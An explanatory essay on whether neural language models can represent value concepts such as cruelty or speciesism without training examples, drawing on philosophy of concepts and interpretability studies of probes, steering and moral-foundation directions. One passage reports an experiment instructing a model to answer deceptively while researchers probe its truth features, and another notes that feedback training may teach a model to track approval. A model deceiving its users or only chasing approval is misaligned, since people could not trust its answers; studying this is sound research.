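# Can a learned model represent concepts of human values that it has no training examples for?

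## What counts as representing a value concept without training examples?

A value concept is a concept that people use to judge things, such as good, bad, right, wrong, fair or cruel. Philosophers call value concepts thin if they only evaluate and thick if they also describe. "Good" and "wrong" are the usual examples of thin concepts. "Cruel" is thick, because to call a man cruel is to condemn him and also to say, roughly, that he made something suffer and either did not mind or enjoyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and boorish alongside cruel. Each value concept has an extension, the set of cases to which it applies. The extension of "cruel" includes pulling the wings off a fly for fun but not stepping on one by accident.

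People acquire value concepts, such as fairness or informed consent, from examples, definitions, arguments and a lot of correction. An artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal numbers, has only its training data. Whether it can learn to represent a value concept without direct examples in that data depends heavily on what "represent" means and on what exactly is missing.

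### How language models learn, and how researchers look inside them

Most of the research concerns language models, which are neural networks for text. Engineers first pretrain the network by having it predict how incomplete passages continue, using an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters slightly after each error. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that predicts text well will not necessarily do other tasks well, so engineers add fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, chosen set. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding) gives a simple case, in which the language model BERT learned first from a large collection of documents and then from sentences labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". For chat assistants, the fine-tuning set often consists of comparisons,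 in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies.

Pretraining text and preference comparisons both count as training data. If the pretraining text never mentioned informed consent, but the comparisons favoured replies that asked permission first, the model still had examples of the concept.

When a trained model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that individual units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space of activations along which a concept is more or less present.

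In a toy example, a network has only two activations per sentence (real models have thousands). A researcher writes sentences about cruelty, such as "The boy pulled the wings off the fly", and harmless ones, such as "The boy watched the fly settle". The activations average (5, 2) for the cruel sentences and (1, 2) for the harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), which is the toy network's direction for cruelty.

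A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. Here it could be the rule "cruel if the first number is above 3". Steering means changing the activations along the direction while the model is running. The researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the harmless sentence moves from (1, 2) to (5, 2). If the network then answers "yes" when asked whether the scene is cruel, the direction affects the network's behavior. The researcher can also delete the direction, which turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), and check whether the network stops detecting cruelty.

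Probes and steering of this kind require the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, it might rebuild the activation (5, 2) from one feature that is active on cruel passages and another that is active on passages about insects. People or other models then have to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it.

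None of these tools is good at proving that a concept is absent. Some concepts do not lie along a straight line, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that "this property is not encoded."

### Three tests of representation

A representation, in the sense used here, is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information about a concept and that the model uses. Harding notes that people in machine learning often apply the word to any internal state of a network. That broader sense is less useful because it doesn't distinguish representations from other internal states. Three tests, from weak to strong, are whether a researcher can read the concept off the activations (a readout test), whether the model's behaviour depends on what the researcher read (a use test), and whether the model sorts unfamiliar cases correctly (a new-case test).

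The readout test is about information in a thin, statistical sense, the sense in which smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature, to borrow the examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states it with the standard formula for mutual information. For an internal state *R* and a feature *z*,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

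where H(z) is the average surprise at learning the value of *z*, and H(z | R) is the surprise that remains once *R* is known. Anything above zero counts as carrying information. In practice researchers train a probe on labelled examples and measure its accuracy on others.

That standard is easy to meet, and it is especially weak when the model had no examples of the concept, because the researcher has to supply the examples that train the probe. A powerful enough probe can learn the concept from those examples, using whatever information the activations contain, and the model then gets credit for what the probe learned. Barez and colleagues recommend making probes as simple as possible and adding a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy may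 come from its own capacity to learn. Even a simple probe can detect something that only correlates with the concept. If every cruel sentence in the toy set mentions tearing or pulling, a probe that seems to detect cruelty may only detect verbs of force.

The use test is stricter because information must also be used to count as represented. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink the printer had in stock. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. Similarly, a network's activations may hold information that no later layer uses.

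An experiment by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, shows how large that gap can be. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with an existing truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting 16 of these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and deleting 54 flipped it on 27 per cent. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. Yet deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's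 reading far more than deleting the shared ones did.

This preprint studies truth in a single model, and truth is not a value concept in the sense used here. Six per cent is also more than zero, and the probe's whole direction did influence the model. The experiment does show that a probe can rely heavily on features the model barely uses, and that the probe's accuracy does not reveal this. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found more extreme mismatches, in both directions, between what probes can recover and what affects the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects between images changed the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the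 answer.

The use test also has limits. A model may store the same information in several places, so that deleting one copy changes nothing. Steering can produce the expected behaviour through some other mechanism, and a direction that works on one set of texts may fail on another. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the model works.

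A model can pass both tests and still have the wrong concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A probe of that classifier could have distinguished "wolf" pictures from the rest, and the classifier certainly relied on the difference, but it would have failed on a wolf in a summer meadow. Similarly, a model whose concept of "cruelty" is really a mixture of blood and screaming would do well on most stories about cruelty, but it would label a difficult birth cruel and miss the cruelty of a parent who calmly stops speaking to a child for a month.

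The new-case test is meant to catch such errors, and it presupposes a standard of correctness. Harding similarly requires that a state be able to misrepresent if it is to count as a representation. The standard is not in dispute for wolves, but it sometimes is for values, because people themselves may not have settled the new case. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites the old rule in American law that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Even a model that had perfectly mastered the older concept could not have found the answer in it. Whether anything determines in advance how a value concept extends to such cases is an old philosophical problem about following rules. A fairer first check on a model would use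 cases that are new to the model but familiar to people.

### Speciesism and five kinds of absence

"No training examples" is as ambiguous as "represent", and the word "speciesism" can illustrate its different meanings. The British animal-rights campaigner Richard Ryder (2023) writes in *Speciesism and Painism* that he invented the word in 1970. It means, in his words, discrimination against animals "merely because they are of another species". According to The Vegan Society's *Animal-Beings/Animal-Things*, he first published the idea in a leaflet he circulated around Oxford in 1970. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word widely known with his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*.

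Examples of speciesism could be missing from a model's training text in at least five ways.

| What is absent | What the text would still hold |
|---|---|
| The labels | Accounts of farms, hunts and laboratories, with nobody judging them as discrimination by species |
| The name | The same accounts, and arguments that people wrong animals, but no single word for the fault |
| The instances | A definition of speciesism, with no account of anyone treating an animal worse because of its species |
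| The combination | Plenty about unfair discrimination among people and plenty about animals, but never the two together |
| A necessary part | Plenty about animals, but no notion of unfair discrimination; or the reverse |

With language models, missing labels are easy to confuse with a missing name, because the pretraining text does not keep labels separate. A sentence such as "that is plain speciesism", next to a description of a slaughterhouse, works as a label. So does a sentence that condemns the slaughterhouse for the same reason without using the word. Labels are absent only if the text describes the cases without making any such judgement.

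A missing name is the kind of gap with an obvious historical counterpart. A library that bought its last book in 1969 doesn't contain the word "speciesism", but it does have the pamphlets of the nineteenth-century campaigners against vivisection, and Jeremy Bentham's argument that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer. It therefore contains examples of the concept and much of the reasoning behind it. If a model learned from this library and passed all three tests for speciesism, it would have represented the concept without having seen the word, which is less surprising than representing it without having seen examples. A concept without a name isn't odd, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often regard concepts as non-linguistic items that can serve as the meanings of words, and Barez and colleagues allow for concepts in neural networks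 that have no natural human description.

The same library is a poor test of a missing combination. Ryder explains speciesism by comparing it to racism and sexism, but the combination of "unfair discrimination" and "species" predates 1970. Bentham had already compared the treatment of animals to the treatment of slaves. An experiment on combination would have to remove passages like his as well as the word "speciesism". Missing instances are even harder to arrange, since almost any large body of text mentions people eating, hunting or caging animals.

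These differences matter because each absence gives the model a different task. If the name is missing from the training data, the model has to group cases it already has. If the combination is missing, it has to combine two familiar ideas, and if instances are missing, it has to identify them from a description. If a necessary part of the concept is missing, it would have to get that part some other way. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

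The meaning of "speciesism" is contested, which makes it an awkward but realistic example. Ryder calls speciesism an irrational prejudice, so in his usage it is wrong by definition. Some writers use the word neutrally, for giving some species priority over others whether or not that is justified, and many people think it often is. A surgeon who saves a child before a dog is speciesist under the neutral definition, but under Ryder's only if species was the whole reason and a bad one. Anyone giving a model the new-case test must first say whose usage sets the standard.

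A model or a person can represent Ryder's concept of speciesism without agreeing with him. For example, a pig farmer who can predict very well what Ryder would call speciesist represents the concept, even if the farmer thinks the idea is nonsense.

### Having a concept, matching it, acting on it

The farmer's case raises three questions that discussions of AI and human values often treat as one: whether a model has the concept, whether its concept matches the human one, and whether the model acts on it.

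A model can have a concept that only partly matches the human one. Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They give the example of young children who watch someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and believe that the tall glass now holds more. An adult and a child might both want to divide the juice fairly and still quarrel because they disagree about what counts as an equal amount. Equal amount is a descriptive concept, and matching a human value concept may depend on many such concepts that do not look like values.

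Sotala describes the problem of building AI systems that first learn human values and then act in accordance with them. A model could do the first without the second. In Yetman's map example, someone who follows the map in the ordinary way will reliably reach the right street, while someone who lines up its compass rose backwards will reliably get lost. It would be strange to say that only the first person has a map. Similarly, a model could use an accurate representation of cruelty to avoid cruel suggestions or to produce them, so bad behaviour does not show that the model lacks the concept.

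A model can also behave well without representing the concept. Fine-tuning on comparisons rewards replies that people prefer, and a model may learn to produce them through a shortcut that tracks approval in the cases it has met. Research does not always distinguish producing preferred replies from representing a value. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", while 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. A change in which replies a model prefers is evidence about the third question, acting. What a model can learn without examples falls under the first two questions, and the evidence for those has to come from its activations and from how it classifies cases that were not in its training.

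## Must a concept come from experience?

A language model has never seen a colour or felt pain. On one old view, this means it cannot have a concept such as cruelty, whatever its activations look like, because such concepts must come from experience and text is not experience. The dispute over where concepts come from is much older than computers, and its main positions have quite different implications for a system that learns only from data.

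### Hume and the missing shade of blue

The Scottish philosopher David Hume opened his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) with a section called *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, where he divided everything in the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations and emotions as a person first has them, and ideas are the fainter copies that appear later in thought. When someone burns a hand, the pain is an impression, and the thought of that pain the next morning is an idea.

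Hume thought people could form complex ideas of things they had never experienced. He could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, for example, without having seen one. But he argued that every simple idea, such as the idea of red, first comes from a simple impression that it exactly resembles. Philosophers now call this the copy principle. His evidence is mostly that impressions come before ideas. To give a child the idea of scarlet, people show the child something scarlet, and nobody tries to produce the sensation by starting with the idea. He says that people born blind have no idea of colour, and that even someone with a working sense of taste has no proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted it.

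Hume then gives a counterexample to his own rule. A man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other shades of blue in front of him, from the deepest to the lightest. He will notice a larger jump between neighbours at one place, and Hume thinks he could imagine the missing shade. But Hume calls the case too unusual to be worth changing the rule for.

The case is ordinary for a learner trained on data. Suppose each shade has a number for its lightness, and the man has seen 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60. The missing shade belongs at 40, even though he has never seen it. Neural networks also arrange their inputs in a space, and a point between two familiar points is available even if no training example fell there. A model whose training text ranged from mild teasing to torture, but left out one degree of cruelty, might represent the missing degree in the same way.

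Hume's exception to the copy principle only helps within a range that the learner already has. The man in his example is missing a single shade and has seen all its neighbours. Someone blind from birth has seen no shades at all, so the copy principle still applies to them because they lack a necessary part of every colour.

How the principle applies to a language model depends on what counts as an impression. If only felt experience counts, the model has no ideas, however much text it is trained on. If training data can count too, the principle becomes a testable claim that a model can combine elements from its data and fill in gaps, but cannot produce a simple element that was absent from the data.

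Hume applied the rule to values too, though less strictly. He thought people could conceive of a virtuous horse because they knew virtue from their own feelings and could attach it to the shape of a horse. But he thought someone gentle by temperament could not form an idea of real cruelty. Such a person lacks the wish to hurt, rather than the experience of being hurt.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

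The American philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone learns a concept from experience at all. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace his argument through versions from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The argument starts from a standard kind of psychology experiment, in which people see shapes and work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. According to Fodor, a participant can only find this out by guessing "small or red" and checking the guess against the examples, and to make the guess she must already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". The examples therefore change what she believes about daxes without giving her any concept she couldn't have expressed before.

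In the early versions, this ruled out learning primitive concepts (those not built from others), because the learner would need the concept to state the hypothesis. Fodor also thought that almost no everyday concepts could be defined in simpler terms, so he concluded that nearly all of them are unlearned, famously including "carburetor".

Fodor later decided that his argument did not need the claim about definitions. He gave the shorter version at a symposium recorded in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). Someone who learns the concept "bachelor" by testing hypotheses must confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man, but anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept. Similarly, a child who guesses that cruel people are those who make others suffer and don't mind must already be able to think about such people.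 In Fodor's view, she has learned only what the word "cruel" stands for. He did not conclude that every concept is present at birth, since a person might acquire one by some process other than learning, as a young bird imprints on its mother.

Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument extends to neural networks, because a network's design fixes which settings of its weights are possible and training only picks among them. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, says more generally that a theory of learning explains how a learner uses data to move among hypotheses, but takes the hypotheses themselves as given.

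A very small network shows what is right about this. It has to decide whether a division of cake between Anna and Ben is unfair. The input *x* is 1 if Anna gets a slice and 0 if she doesn't, and *y* does the same for Ben. The network answers "unfair" if

a*x* + b*y* > t,

and training can adjust a, b and t. The division is unfair when exactly one child gets a slice, so a and b must each be greater than t. It is fair when neither child gets one, so t must be at least 0. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the network calls it unfair when both children get cake. More examples will not help, because no available setting expresses the concept. An extra layer between the inputs and the answer would solve the problem, but training cannot add one.

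Fodor's argument proves fairly little about a large network. Some of the network's possible settings would sort cruel acts from kind ones well, and others would sort them backwards. If a network had a concept whenever some possible setting would produce it, an untrained network would already have every concept it could learn, along with many absurd ones. Sourabh Niyogi, who chaired the 2005 symposium, argued that the puzzle arises because "having a concept" is ambiguous. It can mean that a child can use the concept now or only that she could come to learn it. Rule and Piantadosi also reject the idea that a learner either has a concept or doesn't, and they propose a measure from information theory instead.

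Fodor's objection to how psychologists test for concepts is harder to dismiss. They usually ask people to sort things, for example into cruel and not cruel, and he thought this got the relation between sorting and concepts backwards. People sort by thinking about which things are cruel, so sorting correctly is only evidence that they have the concept. The new-case test is also a sorting test, which is a good reason to combine it with the use test and to choose new cases on which the likely shortcuts fail.

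At the same symposium, Fodor told the psychologist James McClelland that concepts could not be statistical clusters, because clusters don't combine. He saw no general way to derive "brown cow" from a typical cow and an example of brown. What neural networks learn looks much more like clusters than like definitions. If Fodor was right, they should be bad at combining concepts, which experiments can test directly.

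### Carey's placeholders

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey thinks that people learn new primitive concepts. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she argues that children start with a rich set of concepts and still acquire some that are radically different from those. One way they do this is through what she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

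Her best-known example is counting. A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a list of placeholders, words with an order but hardly any meaning. The child can also tell very small groups of objects apart without counting. She attaches the first few words to these groups and notices that the next word in the list goes with one more object. She then extends the pattern to the rest of the list, so that "seven" comes to mean one more than "six", although she could never recognise seven things at a glance.

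Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote another of Carey's examples, in which physics students learn how force, mass and acceleration relate to one another before they can define any of them in terms they already understand. A child could begin to learn "cruel" in the same way. She hears that cruelty is worse than rudeness and that she must not be cruel to the cat, and only later works out what makes an act cruel.

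Rule and Piantadosi describe an objection to this account by the philosopher Georges Rey, who argues that children must already have had the raw ability to express the natural numbers. If so, bootstrapping would increase the range of concepts a child can use, but not the range her mind could in principle express. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, doubts that children construct the whole numbers by Carey's analogy at all. Rey's objection matters a good deal in the dispute with Fodor, but less for a language model, where the question is which patterns training has produced and the model uses.

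Before training, a language model's entry for the word "cruel" is typically a list of random numbers, almost literally a placeholder. Training adjusts the numbers until the entry stands in useful relations to the entries for other words. Rane and colleagues compare bootstrapping to the training of Imagen, an image generator that learned to match pictures to the representations of a finished text model. The words were placeholders that had some meaning from text but no visual meaning yet. A model trained only on text gets neither the pictures nor anything like the child's small groups of objects. It has the relations among the placeholders, and the evidence on colour gives some idea of how much it can learn from them.

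### Colour without sight

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

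Blind participants did worst on colour, even though sighted participants found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned what animals look like from sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best on it. The pattern of disagreements suggested that they were mostly inferring appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, which works much better for the skin of a bat than for the colour of a flamingo.

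A later study by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned how colour works better than they had learned the colours of particular things. Hume's claim that blind people have not the least trace of ideas of colour is therefore wrong about how colour relates to kinds of object. A defender of Hume can still say that the participants lacked the idea of red itself, and the studies don't contradict that.

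Early work on text-only language models found something similar. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the models' internal representations of colour words with a standard map of colours, in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Words for colours that look alike tended to have similar representations, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

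Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes, then asked about other colour words. The largest version of GPT-3 could often place colours missing from the prompt, while the smaller models mostly failed. To check that the model was not just reciting codes from its training text, Patel and Pavlick also changed the codes in a way that preserved the relations between colours, and compared the results with those from randomly scrambled codes. This is close to Hume's missing shade of blue, except that the model already had the relations between colours and needed a few examples to connect them to the codes.

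### Emotion, good and bad

Colour matters for values mainly as an analogy. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales and compared the results with existing human ratings. Seven of the scales were not about any particular sense or movement, including valence (how good or bad a thing is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and dominance (how much control it makes a person feel). Six were about how far people experience the thing through a given sense, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

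Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were pretrained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. When Xu and colleagues used the original instructions for the scales about the body, they got replies that the models had no body, so they asked how human beings experience each thing.

GPT-3.5's valence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average human ratings, where 1 means the two rank the words identically. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93. The correlations were lower for arousal (0.64 for both models) and dominance (0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-4). Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as another person's did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, they found no credible evidence that the model's ratings were less similar. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the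 senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

Valence is about as close as a word-rating task gets to the thin concepts "good" and "bad", and a text-trained model did very well on it. But on interoception, the sense of the body's own state, which includes hunger and many kinds of pain, GPT-3.5 resembled people 1.84 standard deviations less than people resembled each other. It could rank words by how good or bad people find them while having a poor grasp of which ones people feel inside their bodies. GPT-4 narrowed that gap to 0.11. Training on images would not directly supply these sensations, but Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained through one sense can spread to related ones. GPT-4 may also have learned more from text.

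These ratings are answers to questions, so they do not show what pattern inside the model produced them. The models, which date from 2023, lacked experience but still had examples, because their training text included many sentences calling things good or bad and fine-tuning exposed them directly to human judgements. Their training data may even have included some of the published human ratings, although memorising those should also have raised their scores on smell and movement. Valence is also a coarse measure, since a word list can show that a model places "torture" near the bad end, but not whether it can tell cruelty from bad luck.

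### The dictionary problem

According to one well-known objection, a model can have all the right relations between words and still not be thinking about anything outside them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects the character for "horse" with actual horses.

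Harnad's own solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses and build the rest from them, which adapts Hume's distinction between simple and complex ideas to computers. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one at the zoo. On this account, a learner can acquire a concept without examples, but only by building it from symbols connected to the senses, which a text-only model does not have.

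Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that the foundation need not be sensory. They distinguish several meanings of grounding and argue that the important one is reference, the connection that makes an internal state about something in the world. On their account, the state must carry information about the thing and have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. Text can provide the information indirectly. People see snow and write about closed roads and cold feet, and the model's internal states come to depend on what they saw. The history is harder to get from pretraining, which rewards predictions that match the text, whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning on human feedback can reward answers for being right about the world, and Mollo and Millière think this can supply the required history. They also argue that adding a camera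 or a robot body would not automatically solve the problem.

If they are right, a model's representation of "cruel" could be about cruelty and not just the word. But fine-tuning can also teach a model to track approval, so the function of a state shaped by people's feedback might be to track what those people dislike rather than cruelty.

### Does grasping "cruel" require having suffered?

The best argument that a concept must come from experience starts with why cruelty is bad. Cruelty is bad largely because suffering is bad, and suffering is bad because of how it feels. Someone who had never felt anything unpleasant could learn that other people scream, beg and condemn whoever hurt them. She would know that suffering is bad roughly as a blind person knows that blood is red, but she would not understand why people call things cruel in the first place.

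This could also affect how well she sorted new cases. A woman whose father once refused to speak to her for a month can draw on that memory when she hears of a punishment that nobody has described before. A text-trained model has only what people wrote, and people write more about some kinds of pain than others. Xu and colleagues suggest that their models did worst on movement partly because people seldom describe it. Suffering that victims are ashamed of or have no words for could be similarly underrepresented.

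On the other hand, pain is a poor guide to what counts as cruel. A dentist and a torturer may cause exactly the same pain. They differ in why they caused it, whether the other person agreed to it and whether they minded causing it, and none of these is a sensation. Suffering is not enough to give someone the concept of cruelty, since newborn babies suffer and don't have it. The concept doesn't require having experienced the particular suffering either, since most people who know that torture is cruel have never been tortured. Hume's stricter requirement, that one must have felt cruel oneself, would leave kind people with a poor grasp of cruelty, but many of them seem to recognise it well.

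The nearest human test involves people born unable to feel physical pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked twelve of them to judge how much pain various events would cause. The patients' ratings were much like other people's when the researchers described the events in words, but lower and more variable when the patients watched videos of accidents in which the victim showed no visible reaction. Both sides should expect roughly this result. The patients had learned a lot from other people, and they did worse when they had to judge a scene without help. But they had presumably known fear and grief, so they are not a model of a creature that has never felt anything.

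If representation is defined by the three tests, the relational side has the stronger argument, at least where people have written a lot about the kind of suffering involved. But sorting cases well would not show that a model knows what is bad about being hurt, and if grasping "cruel" includes knowing that, the tests cannot settle whether the model grasps it. This problem is much smaller for some other value concepts, such as informed consent, which depends on who knew what and who agreed to it and involves no particular feeling that a model could have missed.

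## What do value concepts look like inside a model, and how do they depend on its data?

GPT-3.5 could rank words by how good or bad people find them, but its ratings do not show how the model produced them. Three studies from 2026 looked inside language models for value concepts such as care, fairness and courage. The models had all been trained on a great deal of moral talk, so none of the studies shows a model learning a value concept without examples. They show what a representation of a value looks like when examples are plentiful, and how easily a researcher can mistake something else for such a representation. The best evidence on what happens as examples become rarer comes from work on toxic language and on facts, such as which instrument a musician plays.

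### Directions for moral concerns

Two of the three studies take their concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. According to this theory, people's moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. A rival theory explains all moral judgements in terms of perceived harm.

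Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of each. They started with a published collection of one-sentence scenes in which somebody does something wrong. A language model wrote more scenes in the same style, and human experts checked them. The resulting set had more than 200 scenes for each of five moral foundations, and about as many for breaches of mere convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a wedding. For each foundation, they averaged the activations for its scenes and subtracted the average for the others, as in the toy example of cruelty.

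They then tried these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, scoring each post by how far its activation lay along the direction. In all seven pretrained models, and for all five foundations, posts labelled with that foundation tended to score higher than a baseline group. The difference was usually largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. The models had not been fine-tuned, so the only moral judgements they had learned from were those in ordinary text.

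The directions pass the readout test on messy text written by real people, but not by much. For the weakest cases, Yu and colleagues report only that a randomly chosen labelled post should score higher than a randomly chosen baseline post more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also took each result from the layer where the difference was largest. In about a third of the layers of the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama, the labelled posts fell on the wrong side of the baseline.

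Fine-tuning the models to give better replies had inconsistent effects on the directions. It cut Llama's share of wrong-way layers from 33 to 4 per cent and made the care foundation much easier to read off, but in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it made all five moral foundations harder to read off.

### One moral alarm or several concepts?

A model might pass all of these readout tests with a single signal for "this is about morality". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such a signal in three open models from the OLMo family. He trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations, using 40 pairs of sentences per foundation. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A language model wrote the pairs from handwritten examples. Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy in at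 least one layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 per cent.

The angles between the six directions are more informative. Reblitz-Richardson measured them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. The average would be close to 1 if the six directions all reflected a single general moral signal, and close to 0 if the six concepts were unrelated. In a middle layer of the smallest model, it was 0.26, so the directions are distinct but have something in common.

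To judge whether a similarity of 0.26 among the moral probes was high, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Their average similarity was only 0.013, but it rose to 0.53 when he rebuilt them with the same neutral sentences for all of them. The choice of neutral sentences alone can therefore produce twice the overlap he found among the moral concepts. His moral probes avoided this problem because each sentence had its own neutral partner.

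It is less clear that the six directions share something specifically moral. Sentences about betrayal and oppression are more upsetting than their neutral partners, so the shared part could be emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson says he did not run the comparison that would separate emotional charge from moral content. Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their scenes and found that the moral ones were not uniformly more negative than the breaches of convention. This makes a simple "bad" signal a less likely explanation of their directions, but it doesn't settle what the OLMo directions share.

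Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which ended up together in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers. But the test could not have confirmed the prediction at the usual standard of statistical significance, because there are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, and a random split would match the theory one time in ten.

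He thinks the arrangement follows the statistics of the training text. Care and sanctity are both about protecting something, so people may write about them in similar ways. This is plausible, but he infers it from the arrangement rather than from counts of what the text contained. The foundations are not the main way the model organises moral text. When he used an algorithm to group the activations without the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

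In a more worrying check, he recalculated the directions from an independent set of published scenes and compared them with his own. The two directions for care had a similarity of only 0.19, and no foundation had a similarity above 0.21. By the same method, different foundations within his own set had an average similarity of about 0.41. The direction for care therefore depended at least as much on whose sentences he used as on the difference between care and, say, fairness. He reasonably attributes this in part to having only five published scenes per foundation, but it is still a reason not to call any one of these directions the model's concept of care.

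### What happens when two values conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. Care and authority conflict here, and a model might represent the dilemma as a mixture of the two. He trained a probe for each kind of dilemma and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane containing the two component directions:

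S = ‖proj(*w*)‖²,

where *w* is the dilemma's direction, with length 1, and proj(*w*) is its shadow on the plane. S is 1 if the dilemma is nothing but a mixture of its components, and 0 if it has nothing to do with them.

Suppose a model has three activations, with care along (1, 0, 0) and authority along (0, 1, 0). A dilemma direction of (0.25, 0.25, 0.935) has the projection (0.25, 0.25, 0) onto the plane of care and authority, so S = 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The direction has equal components along care and authority, but its largest component is along the third axis.

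The real dilemmas showed much the same pattern. Their average S was 0.118 at the best layer, compared with 0.044 for planes made from the wrong foundations, such as loyalty and sanctity for the nurse's dilemma. The right components explained 2.7 times as much as the wrong ones, and the ratio was nearly the same in the other two models. The two components contributed about equally in almost every case.

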